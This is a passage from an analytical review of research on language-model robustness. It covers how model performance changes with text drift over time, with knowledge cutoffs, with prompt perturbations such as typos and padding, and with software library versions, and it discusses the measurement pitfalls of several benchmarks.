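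*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported that larger models declined faster on newly published Wikipedia text, with a correlation of 0.504 between size and rate of decline. The link with size was weaker on BBC news. The Wikipedia result is weaker evidence against scale than it appears, because models barely declined on that source and the correlation describes differences among nearly flat slopes. GPT-4o classified about 98% of a sample of the new Wikipedia text as historical and 92% of the BBC sample as recent.

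Drift can also make text easier for models to predict. Zhu and colleagues found that this happened suddenly to scientific abstracts around March 2024, and suggested that people had begun to write more like chatbots.

The passage of time does not hurt performance on some tasks. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) found strong evidence of deterioration in models without pretraining, but models built on pretrained ones did not deteriorate on every task. That agrees with the 2020 finding that pretraining made models more robust to new kinds of text. Classifying a document or finding the names in it mostly requires knowledge of the language, which changes slowly.

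### One model for each year of the web

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) contains the most detailed recent measurements of how text changes over time. It covers three collections of web pages that developers use for pretraining, all drawn from the public archive Common Crawl. Between 2013 and 2025, the documents grew longer and easier to compress, and the mix of subjects moved away from that of 2013 in almost every year.

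Some of this change comes from the archive itself. The sharpest yearly changes came in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled. Text that looks machine-generated also rose steeply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the other trends had begun well before that.

To see whether the changes affect a model, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model from scratch on each year's text in each collection. Every model had 411 million parameters and was trained on 8.2 billion tokens. The researchers tested each model on text from its own year and the other years.

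Their measure is excess loss. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, then

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

The second term is the loss of the model trained on the test year itself. Subtracting it removes the effect of some years' text being harder for every model. Here is an example with invented losses:

| | Tested on 2015 text | Tested on 2020 text |
|---|---|---|
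| Trained on 2015 text | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Trained on 2020 text | 3.05 | 3.10 |

The 2020 model has a lower loss on 2015 text than on 2020 text, so judged by raw loss, it looks better at the past than at the present. Its excess loss on 2015 text is 3.05 − 3.00 = 0.05, and the 2015 model's excess loss on 2020 text is 3.20 − 3.10 = 0.10. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two models' perplexities are about 5% and 10.5% higher than that of a model trained on text from the test year. These percentages are easy to compare with the ones from 2021.

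In all three collections, excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were close, and it rose smoothly as the gap grew. As in the invented example, it rose faster when the model had to predict text from later years, which is the situation developers always face. The likely reason for the faster rise is that people in 2020 still wrote about 2015, while nobody in 2015 could write about the events of 2020.

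This is good evidence that web text keeps changing and that the change makes a model perform worse, even with no single dramatic event. But all the models are the same size, between the two sizes that Lazaridou and colleagues compared, so we can't tell from them whether a larger model would be affected less. Each model was also trained on only one year of text, whereas developers train commercial models on everything they can collect up to the cutoff. Pages seem to be dated by the year Common Crawl saved them, which may be long after they were written. This probably blurs the differences between years and makes the measured drift smaller than the real one.

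### Predicting next year's score

Thomas and colleagues then asked what drift means for people reading a benchmark. They tested 13 open models, six of which they also ran with reasoning switched on (19 configurations in total), on 12 datasets of dated examples. The tasks included classifying patents, matching court decisions to the cases they cite, and rating software vulnerabilities.

A benchmark usually reports one score for questions from many years, so its readers in effect use the average of past scores to predict future scores. The researchers compared this with using only the latest score. Suppose a model scores 70%, 68% and 66% on questions from three successive years. The average gives a prediction of 68% for the fourth year, and the latest score gives 66%. If the model then scores 64%, the predictions are off by 4 and 2 points.

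| | Average error using all earlier scores | Average error using the latest score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated datasets, by year | 3.1 points | 2.0 points | 35.1% |
| Dated datasets, by month | 2.2 points | 1.7 points | 19.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, by month | 15.5 points | 8.5 points | 45.1% |

LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems that its maintainers keep extending. The figures cover 28 models on problems from May 2023 to April 2025. The yearly improvement of about a third is roughly one point, which many users would never notice, but the 7-point improvement on LiveCodeBench is large enough to matter.

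Thomas and colleagues tested whether their result arose because the models had seen the older programming problems in training. They used only problems published after each model's training cutoff, both for the prediction and for the history behind it, and the latest score still cut the error by 39%.

Old scores can also lead a buyer to the wrong model. In one of the 12 datasets, models sort scientific papers into subject categories by title. For all 11 years that the researchers tried to predict, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average past score, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best model in 10 of them. Choosing by the latest yearly score roughly halved the number of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

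These results show that scores depend on the date of the questions, but they don't show that models get worse after their cutoff. Without reasoning or web access, GPT-5.6 Sol and the related model Luna did worse on later questions in SCIDOCA, which asks which papers a passage cites, but better on later questions in StreamingQA, which asks about the news. Both models stayed the same across all years of questions.

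StreamingQA's questions run from 2007 to 2020, and GPT-5.6 came out in 2026. All of them concern events from well before its training ended, so the rise can't be a post-cutoff effect. It may reflect how much more the web contains about 2020 than about 2007. The fall on SCIDOCA may come from reference lists growing longer, which would make the task harder because models choose from all the papers that an article cites.

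Another result also suggests that the questions changed. The researchers split each prediction error into a part common to all 19 models and a part specific to each one. For the monthly scores, the advantage of using the latest score fell from 19.8% to 3.3% once they removed the common part. Most of the month-to-month change was therefore shared by all the models, as one would expect if the questions had become easier or harder. With yearly scores, more of the advantage remained (25.5%), so the models also diverged from one another.

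Even a drop in accuracy that starts exactly at the training cutoff may have little or nothing to do with changes in the world. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on scientific papers spanning 26 months. Accuracy did not decline after the cutoff on questions written by a language model, but it did on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. A model can fill in a blank more easily if it has seen the exact sentence, so the decline may only show that the models had not memorised the newer papers.

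## Whether larger and newer models are less sensitive to prompts

Making a model larger can't teach it facts from after its training cutoff, but it might well make the model insensitive to a typo or a stray line break. The results so far are mixed. Sclar, Su and their colleagues found large swings in models from 2023 and 2024, while Qin and colleagues, who examined the internals of 50 open models, found that the larger ones were steadier. A better test would compare several sizes of the same model, include leading commercial systems, and change the prompts without changing the questions.

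Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) came closest to doing this in *Brittlebench*. They tested six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, plus Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and popular misconceptions. They ran GPT-5 with "minimal" reasoning, which many evaluators use to save computation. The newest of the eight models dates from late 2025, so all of them are at least a generation behind today's best.

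### How Brittlebench changes a prompt

Brittlebench makes 15 kinds of change, in four groups:

- **Word-level noise:** typos, missing stopwords (such as "of" and "the"), merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and random runs of up to ten spaces.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the text.
- **Augmentation:** a persona for the model, an emotional appeal, or an explanatory paraphrase added to the question.
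- **Paraphrasing:** rewrites by GPT-4o that change the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or anything GPT-4o likes.

A change counts as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. Romanou and colleagues checked the four kinds of change most likely to fail this test (typos, missing stopwords, merged words and split words). They had GPT-5 compare 2,400 altered questions with the originals, and it found only five that had lost something essential, for example because a split had broken up "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time.

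The check is careful, but the judges saw the original question beside the altered one, which makes a garbled word easy to decipher. The tested model sees only the altered version. The default setting also gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, which is far more typos than most people make. However, the software leaves equations and mathematical expressions alone, so a typo can't turn one sum into another.

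### Average drops by model

Romanou and colleagues summarised each model's losses by averaging the largest drop from each of the four groups of changes. This makes every model look worse than it would on a typical altered prompt. The last column of the table gives the unweighted average of the published drops for all 15 changes.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Average of the four worst drops | Average of all 15 drops |
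|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 11.45 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 5.72 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 4.23 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 4.60 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 6.63 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 3.57 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 5.13 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 2.58 | 1.5 |

The Llama results support the claim that size helps, since the 70B model lost much less than the 8B model by either average. The Qwen results barely support it, since the middle-sized model had the largest drop and the three sizes are almost level over all 15 changes. The Qwen 8B figure is high mainly because of one odd change, the five quotation marks at each end, which lowered its score by 16.5 points, while spaces in the same positions did not lower it at all.

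A much smaller model can also be less sensitive to prompts than a large one. In a reduced test on three of the benchmarks, without the paraphrases, Phi-4-mini lost 4.75 points, while Llama 3.1 70B lost 7.14. Differences between model families seem to matter at least as much as size.

GPT-5 lost more over the 15 changes than any model except Llama 3.1 8B, but the pattern of its losses is strange. Padding barely lowered its score, while every other change lowered it by at least 3.5 points. That includes spaces around punctuation, which lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Ten quite different changes each lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, which looks more like the effect of one difference between the original run and the altered ones than of ten separate weaknesses. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so their scores can't rule this out.

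### Typos still hurt, but padding matters less

Averaging the four groups also hides how differently they behave.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
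| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Word-level noise lowered every model's score by 6.5 to 9.4 points. The differences between models are too small to mean much, because the results vary greatly between benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval is 4.2 to 10.1 points for Opus 4.5 and 5.0 to 17.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The most harmful kind of noise also varied between models. Random runs of spaces were the most harmful for Opus 4.5 but lowered the three Qwen models' scores by only 1.2 to 2.5 points.

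A larger model can look more fragile if we compare the ratio of error rates with and without typos. Typos raised Qwen 3 32B's error rate from 18.5% to 26.0%, a factor of 1.41, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 56.5% to 65.8%, a factor of 1.16, although Qwen remained far more accurate.

The losses from padding, in contrast, fell from 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B to under 2 for the two commercial models. Some of this improvement probably has little to do with understanding, since larger models may simply be better at following the answer format. In a version of the test with worked examples, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score to 10.7%, about half what random guessing would get on questions with four or five options. Wrong choices alone wouldn't explain a score that low. The scoring software accepted only an answer between two particular tags, so the model presumably often failed to supply one,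 the kind of scoring failure that Hua and colleagues described.

Paraphrasing the questions barely lowered the open models' scores, and both Llama 3.1 models scored about 2 to 3 points higher on the paraphrases. This seems to contradict Mizrahi and Cao's results, but Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions plainer when it rewrote them.

They also tried two tasks in which models write out their answers. On one of them, a set of programming exercises called HumanEval, word-level noise cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the broken words into their programs, writing "numbe r" as a variable name, for example, and the programs failed to run. A space inside a variable name is more than a surface change to a programmer, so these drops are weak evidence of prompt sensitivity.

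The two 70B Llama models are the best evidence on training, because they have the same number of parameters and Meta released one several months after the other. The newer model lost less to padding (6.7 points against 10.5) and to an added persona (1.0 against 5.3). With five line breaks at each end of the text, the older model lost 8.1 points and the newer one lost none. They lost nearly the same amount to typos, 7.1 and 7.5 points. So better training, without more parameters, can make a model less sensitive to layout but leave it about as sensitive to typos.

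### A rising brittleness share

Romanou and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt and how much from some questions being harder than others. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The total variance of these scores then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

If the model gets a question right under a share p of the wordings, the variance within that question is p(1 − p). This is 0 if the model is always right or always wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if it is right half the time. V_prompt is the average of these values over all questions, and V_item is the variance of p across questions. The brittleness share is V_prompt divided by the sum of V_prompt and V_item.

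This share can rise even if the model's instability stays the same. For example, on a ten-question test, a newer model may have learned to answer the one question that an older model always got wrong.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always right | 8 | 9 |
| Questions always wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Questions right half the time | 1 | 1 |
| Average accuracy | 85% | 95% |
| Total variance | 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 |
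| V_prompt | 0.25 / 10 = 0.025 | 0.25 / 10 = 0.025 |
| Brittleness share | 20% | 53% |

Both models' answers vary across prompts on exactly one question in ten. The share of variance due to prompts rose from 20% to 53% only because no questions are consistently hard for the newer model. The share should therefore be read alongside the total variance.

The published shares of variance are roughly half for most of the open models and a little over a quarter for the commercial ones. The commercial models also had less total variance. Together, these differences mean that their answers flipped less often, so this part of the evidence favours the newer and stronger models more than the paper's conclusion suggests.

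The same caution applies to comparisons of benchmarks. More than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA came from the prompts, and Romanou and colleagues think this is because many models have nearly mastered these benchmarks. That is plausible for MMLU. GPQA's graduate-level questions are much harder, and the cause may be guessing, since a model that guesses on most questions will be right under some wordings and wrong under others.

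V_prompt also includes some ordinary randomness. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to a question by chance, whatever the wording. If researchers run each wording once, they will see the answer change between wordings and attribute the change to the wording. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and treat V_prompt as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt. The problem is probably worst for commercial models, whose answers can vary between identical requests even on the most predictable settings.

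### Whether reasoning helps

Step-by-step reasoning might help a model recover from typos such as "teh" for "the". Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with the three most damaging kinds of word-level noise. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With reasoning, it fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38 points. The difference between the two drops is statistically detectable but too small to matter to a user. The error ratio was also nearly the same, at 1.35 without reasoning and 1.34 with it.

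These accuracies are much higher than Opus 4.5's 78.6% in the main test, and the drops are smaller. The main test weighted the six benchmarks equally, whereas this one pooled all the questions, so large benchmarks counted for more. This test also left out any question for which the software couldn't extract an answer. If noise sometimes stops a model from answering in the required form, leaving out those questions understates the damage.

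Romanou and colleagues suspect that noise in the prompt worsens the reasoning itself. GPT-5 rated the quality of Opus 4.5's reasoning about 2 points lower out of 100 when the prompt contained noise, and highly rated reasoning tended to end in correct answers. But GPT-5 was given the correct answers, so its ratings may partly reflect whether the reasoning was leading to them.

A second test found that reasoning made matters worse. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrupted one character in 10% of the words of each prompt, either replacing it with one from a neighbouring key on the keyboard or swapping it with the letter beside it. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

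| Model | Original prompts | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these studies, though OpenAI has since replaced it. With reasoning off, it was about as steady as GPT-4o, which is two years older. With high reasoning, it lost 14.7 points to neighbouring-key typos, about as much as Llama-3.1-8B. Inserting "um" or "you know" made almost no difference to the open models, so longer, chattier prompts don't explain the losses.

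The arithmetic results suggest that some of the apparent sensitivity comes from typos that change the problem itself. In GSM8K problems that the four open models had solved, a correct answer turned wrong 77% of the time when the typo landed on a number, and 33% of the time when it did not. A typo can turn 14 into 15 with nothing else in the problem to show the change, and a model that solves the altered problem correctly is then marked wrong. Such typos fall outside the definition of prompt sensitivity because they change the correct answer. They may also help explain why reasoning didn't protect GPT-5.4, since careful arithmetic on the wrong number still gives the wrong answer.

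Zhu and colleagues confirmed that where typos appear matters more than how many there are. They added an irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems and put typos either in that sentence or in the sentences needed for the solution. Typos in the necessary sentences lowered scores by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for typos in the irrelevant one, a statistically significant difference.

Not all of the loss comes from numbers, because a typo also changes how a model breaks text into tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, while a misspelled one may become several rare fragments, even if a person would hardly notice the mistake. When the researchers corrupted words with errors typical of scanned documents, Llama-3.3-70B lost almost nothing, even though these errors split words into more fragments than ordinary typos did. They think the scanning errors produced fragments that had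 already appeared in the model's training data. This is the most direct sign in these studies that unfamiliar text, and therefore distribution shift, is part of the cause.

Larger models were somewhat less sensitive to typos. At 70 billion parameters, swapped letters no longer reduced accuracy on a reading test, but they still lowered it by 13 points on GSM8K. Asking a 70B model to correct the typos before a smaller model answered recovered the lost accuracy in only one of four conditions.

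### A law exam and questions about pictures

The strongest evidence that reasoning models have become steady across prompts comes from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 multiple-choice questions from past versions of the exam, giving each model every question under three prompts. The first prompt only asked for the answer, the second told the model that it was an instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a method for eliminating wrong options, and the third told it to reply with a single letter.

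| Model | Plain question | Expert and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

Ku found no significant difference between prompts for any model. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also showed that any real difference was smaller than 2 points. This requires an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the sample was too small.

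The table is weaker evidence than it looks that larger models are less sensitive to prompts, since the two small models hardly varied either. Ku couldn't prove that their differences were below 2 points, but the largest observed gap was only 1.5. All eight models think before they answer, whatever the prompt, and that may matter more than size. Switching off thinking lowered the accuracy of leading models by up to 8 points, which shows that thinking helps them solve the questions but not that it makes them less sensitive to wording. The test also contained no typos, padding or layout changes, and a model that gets 98.8% right makes only about a dozen mistakes, which leaves little room to detect sensitivity.

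Ku's results also suggest that small tests can exaggerate prompt sensitivity. On a newer exam of just 77 questions, the distilled Llama 8B scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, but these large differences disappeared on the larger set.

A model's stability across prompts can also follow partly from its accuracy. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a "scaling law" that concerns prompts, not model size. They collected one model's answers to 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, and found that scores varied less for instructions with higher average scores. Scores were capped at 100, so high scores had little room to vary. The same ceiling applies to a model that has nearly mastered a benchmark.

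The evidence on model size is mixed for questions about pictures. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, presented each question in 48 formats, combining four kinds of option label (such as A, a, 1 and I), four ways of punctuating the label and three ways of separating the options. They also rotated the order of the options, so that a preference for one position couldn't explain the results. The table shows the highest and lowest accuracy on V\*Bench, a test of fine detail in high-resolution images.

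| Model | Lowest | Highest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7% | 81.7% | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9% | 81.5% | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.3% | 36.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.8% | 47.7% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.2% | 61.4% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.6% | 71.8% | 4.2 |

The larger Qwen's scores varied less across formats than the smaller one's, the larger Gemma's varied more, and the two GPT-5.2 models had the same spread. (The paper's text gives the smaller Qwen's spread as 7.1 points, but the highest and lowest scores it reports are 9.1 points apart.) The larger models still usually scored higher, with Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5.2-mini beating their smaller counterparts in all 48 formats and the larger Qwen doing so in 41.

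Part of the cause is again how models divide text into tokens. In some models, "(A" is a single token, so the bare letter "A" that they are supposed to answer with never appears in the prompt as a separate token. Accuracy often fell in formats where this happened. Gemma-3 always kept the letter separate, and it varied least across formats in the main comparison of seven models. Models in one family often share a tokenizer (the software that divides the text), so a larger version can have the same problem as a smaller one. This may be one reason size alone doesn't reliably help.

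### Training on many phrasings

If unfamiliar wording causes part of the problem, developers could train models on many wordings of each task. Sadrieh tested this with four models that had not yet been instruction-trained. One had 0.6 billion parameters, one had 1 billion, and two had 8 billion. He trained them on 48 datasets, using either one wording or several per dataset, and tested them on 11 datasets from tasks not included in the training.

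Training on a shuffled mix of phrasings raised the average score of all four models by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on a single phrasing. Scores measured how much a model's answer overlapped with the reference answer. For the two small models, adding phrasings also raised the score under the worst phrasing and made individual results vary less. Most of the gain came from the first few added phrasings.

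Some of this benefit comes from familiarity with the training phrasings. The models trained on several phrasings had a larger advantage on tests that reused those phrasings than on tests with new tasks and new phrasings. This fits the idea that a change in wording can be a distribution shift, and it means developers can't expect training on a few phrasings per task to cover whatever users will type.

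Merging the conflicting updates from different phrasings nearly halved the variability of individual answers in the small models but had no such advantage in the 8B models. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, a training method that takes less compute because it trains a small set of new parameters and leaves the originals unchanged. He thinks the merging can't line up LoRA's updates properly. But he used LoRA for both large models and neither small one, so the experiment can't separate this explanation from an effect of size.

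The stability measure can also make a model look more stable than it is, because it covers only questions that the model gets right under at least one phrasing. If the model sometimes answered a question correctly before training but never does afterwards, that question drops out of the calculation and the model looks more stable. Sadrieh inspected six examples by hand. The merged model gave the same answer under every phrasing in four of them, and in one of those four the answer was wrong.

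Another method penalises a model whenever its answers to two phrasings of a question diverge. It gave the best results on Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than ordinary training on a single phrasing. Sadrieh attributes the poor Qwen results to the penalty working only on the tasks and phrasings used in training. The gap between the best and worst phrasing was smaller in the 8B Llama than in the 1B one (21.7 points against 28.7), but larger in the large Qwen model than in the small one.

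### An experiment that would separate the causes

Most of these studies compare released models, which differ in size, data, tokenizer and later training all at once. A cleaner test would take one family of open models in three sizes, with the same tokenizer and pretraining data, and test each size after pretraining, after instruction training and after reasoning training. If sensitivity fell from the small to the large model at every stage, the drop could be attributed to size, whereas if it fell only between stages, it could be attributed to the later training.

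The prompts should include both real mistakes from people's messages and artificial ones, and the researchers would have to leave every number unchanged. Annotators should judge each altered question without seeing the original. The questions should also be hard enough that no model gets nearly all of them right.

Each prompt would need several runs, including repeats of the unaltered prompt. Romanou and colleagues set out the mathematics for this case, in which the variance has three parts:

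Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt + V_run.

V_run is the variation between identical runs. Repeating each prompt makes it possible to subtract this variation from what would otherwise look like an effect of wording. With 1,000 questions, 16 prompts each (the original and 15 altered versions) and ten runs of each prompt, one model would produce 160,000 answers. Xie and colleagues collected 132,000 from a single model, so testing nine models would be expensive but feasible.

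The researchers should score every answer with both strict software and a judge that accepts any clear statement of the right option. A drop that appears only under strict scoring would be a formatting problem. If the drop appeared under both in the largest reasoning model, with the numbers intact and random variation removed, it would be hard to argue that scale and training had solved the problem.

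## Whether newer data, search or size closes the gap after the cutoff

A model may do worse on recent questions because it lacks particular facts, such as the name of a new minister, while still reasoning about recent material as well as it does about older material. Or it may handle recent material badly in general, for example by treating anything unfamiliar as false. Newer training data or a search engine should fix the first problem but may not fix the second.

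### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

Researchers need to know a model's cutoff date before they can measure what happens after it. Developers often publish a date, but it can differ by years from the one the model gives when asked. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, instead measured the date with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week. They removed by hand any question that a model could answer without having read the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. Another language model marked each answer from 0 to 2.

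They then put the scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to look for sudden falls. PELT divides the timeline into segments so that the scores within each one are as similar as possible, with a penalty for every extra boundary. If a model averages 1.6 every month until June and 0.2 every month afterwards, a boundary in June explains nearly all the variation. A second boundary would explain too little of the rest to outweigh its penalty.

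| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

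The cutoff dates that developers state are mostly right to within a few months, although GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge faded ten months before its stated cutoff. Asking a model for its own cutoff is much less reliable.

Claude Sonnet 4 has two boundaries because its knowledge declined in steps. Its average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such models went through several stages of training, with less text from the later period. That may be right, but 13 of the 35 models they tested, from nine companies, have a boundary between 12 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same fortnight. The questions may instead have become harder at that point, or the models may have shared a source of web text that contained less from then on.

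Part of the fall in score comes from models declining to answer, as with GPT-4 in *DecodingTrust*. Models were prompted to say "I don't know" when unsure, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions after its second boundary. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% after its boundary and got most of the rest wrong. Pęzik and colleagues therefore count refusals separately.

### Software libraries that keep changing

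Even an exact cutoff date doesn't show how accurate a model is about the months just before it. Programming is a good place to check, because each software version has a precise release date. Maintainers of Python libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, add, change and remove functions with each release. Many projects stay on an old version for years, and helping with one requires knowledge of how the library worked at that version.

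In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tracked the public functions of three scientific libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy) across 29 versions. They called a function "stable" if it took the same inputs in every version and "evolving" if the maintainers had added, removed or changed it. They then asked 13 models roughly 124,000 questions, without tools or reasoning. Depending on the question, the model had to fill in a missing function call in real code, name a function from its description, or list a function's inputs from memory.

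The researchers grouped the releases by how long before or after each model's published cutoff they appeared. Scores on evolving functions fell by 4.8 points across the releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it, while scores on stable functions stayed flat. The models therefore seem to lack particular facts about functions that changed, rather than the general ability to program with newer releases. The stable functions are a weaker control than they appear, though, because when the task is to list the inputs of a function that never changed, the question is the same for every version and a flat line is almost guaranteed.

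The decline before the cutoff is more surprising. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all have cutoffs later than every version in the test, yet they did worse on evolving functions, and the gap grew towards the newest releases. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to how much code used each version by the time of training. A function released a few months before the cutoff may appear in a handful of projects, while one from five years earlier appears in thousands. They did not count the code, so this is a hypothesis. Another possibility is that the newest functions are more specialised, and that models would know them less well at any age.

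A stated cutoff is a poor guide to what a model reliably knows. A programmer using a library version released two months before the cutoff should still check the documentation.

The models rarely named a function from a different version. More often they named the wrong function from the right version or invented one. They mixed up versions more when listing a function's inputs, where up to 14% of the inputs they gave belonged to another version. Such an error can be hard to notice because the code looks right to anyone who learned that other version of the library.

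### What a larger model gains

The strongest claim that size does not close the gap comes from FreshBench, the set of dated texts behind *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024). According to *Asking For An Old Friend*, newer models were more capable but often declined faster on text from after their release. However, Pęzik and colleagues point out that FreshBench treats each model's release date as its cutoff. They measured that GPT-4o's knowledge ended ten months before its release and DeepSeek V3.1's thirteen months before. FreshBench counts text from those months as "before the cutoff" although the model never read it, which lowers the earlier score and makes the later decline look smaller than it was. The delay differs between models, so it partly determines how they rank by speed of decline.

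As with the models that Longpre and colleagues trained, a model's score may fall faster only because it started higher. In *LLMLagBench*, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.88 just before its last boundary and 0.13 after it, while the 4B version fell from 0.36 to 0.14. The larger model lost more than three times as much, and the two finished with nearly the same score. The larger model also declined to answer 46% of the later questions, against 13% for the smaller one, so its extra size apparently helped it recognize questions it couldn't answer.

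The best test of the effect of model size in *LibEvoBench* is the Qwen3.5 family, whose three models had the same training data. The table gives average scores over all versions.

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 70.5 | 62.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

The three models' scores on evolving functions fell almost in parallel from the oldest version to the newest. Lazaridou and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021 with much smaller models. But the 397B model scored higher on the evolving functions than the 35B model did on the stable ones, so the larger model is still the better choice for a programmer.

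### What newer training data restores

The obvious remedy is to train the model on newer text. Retraining a leading model from scratch is very expensive, so developers may prefer to continue pretraining a finished model, though the usual worry is that the new text will overwrite old knowledge. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on educational web pages that Common Crawl had collected after the model's cutoff, and tested it on dated true/false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news.

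They reported macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one.

| News questions | Average gain in macro-F1 | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| From before the model's cutoff | 0.027 | 5 of 6 |
| From after the cutoff | 0.043 | 5 of 6 |
| From pages published after all the new training text | 0.028 | 5 of 6 |

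Every model's average accuracy on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original. The experiment ran on one machine with eight GPUs. Six billion tokens of carefully selected text worked about as well as 40 billion tokens of more mixed quality.

The last row is the most interesting because no training page could have reported those events. Öncel and colleagues take the gain there as evidence that the models did more than memorise articles. One explanation is that newer text updates the models' background knowledge, such as who holds which office, which helps them answer questions about next month's news. But the gain is almost the same on questions from before the cutoff, which suggests that the extra training may simply have made the models better at this kind of question, whatever its date.

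In the published results, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 4.1 points for those from after the cutoff and only 0.5 points for those from before it, which looks like new knowledge. On true/false questions, the gains were 4.6 points after the cutoff and 5.4 points before it, so they have little to do with time. Individual answers also changed much more than the averages suggest. On the later true/false questions, OLMo2-7B changed 25% of its answers from wrong to right and 13% from right to wrong.

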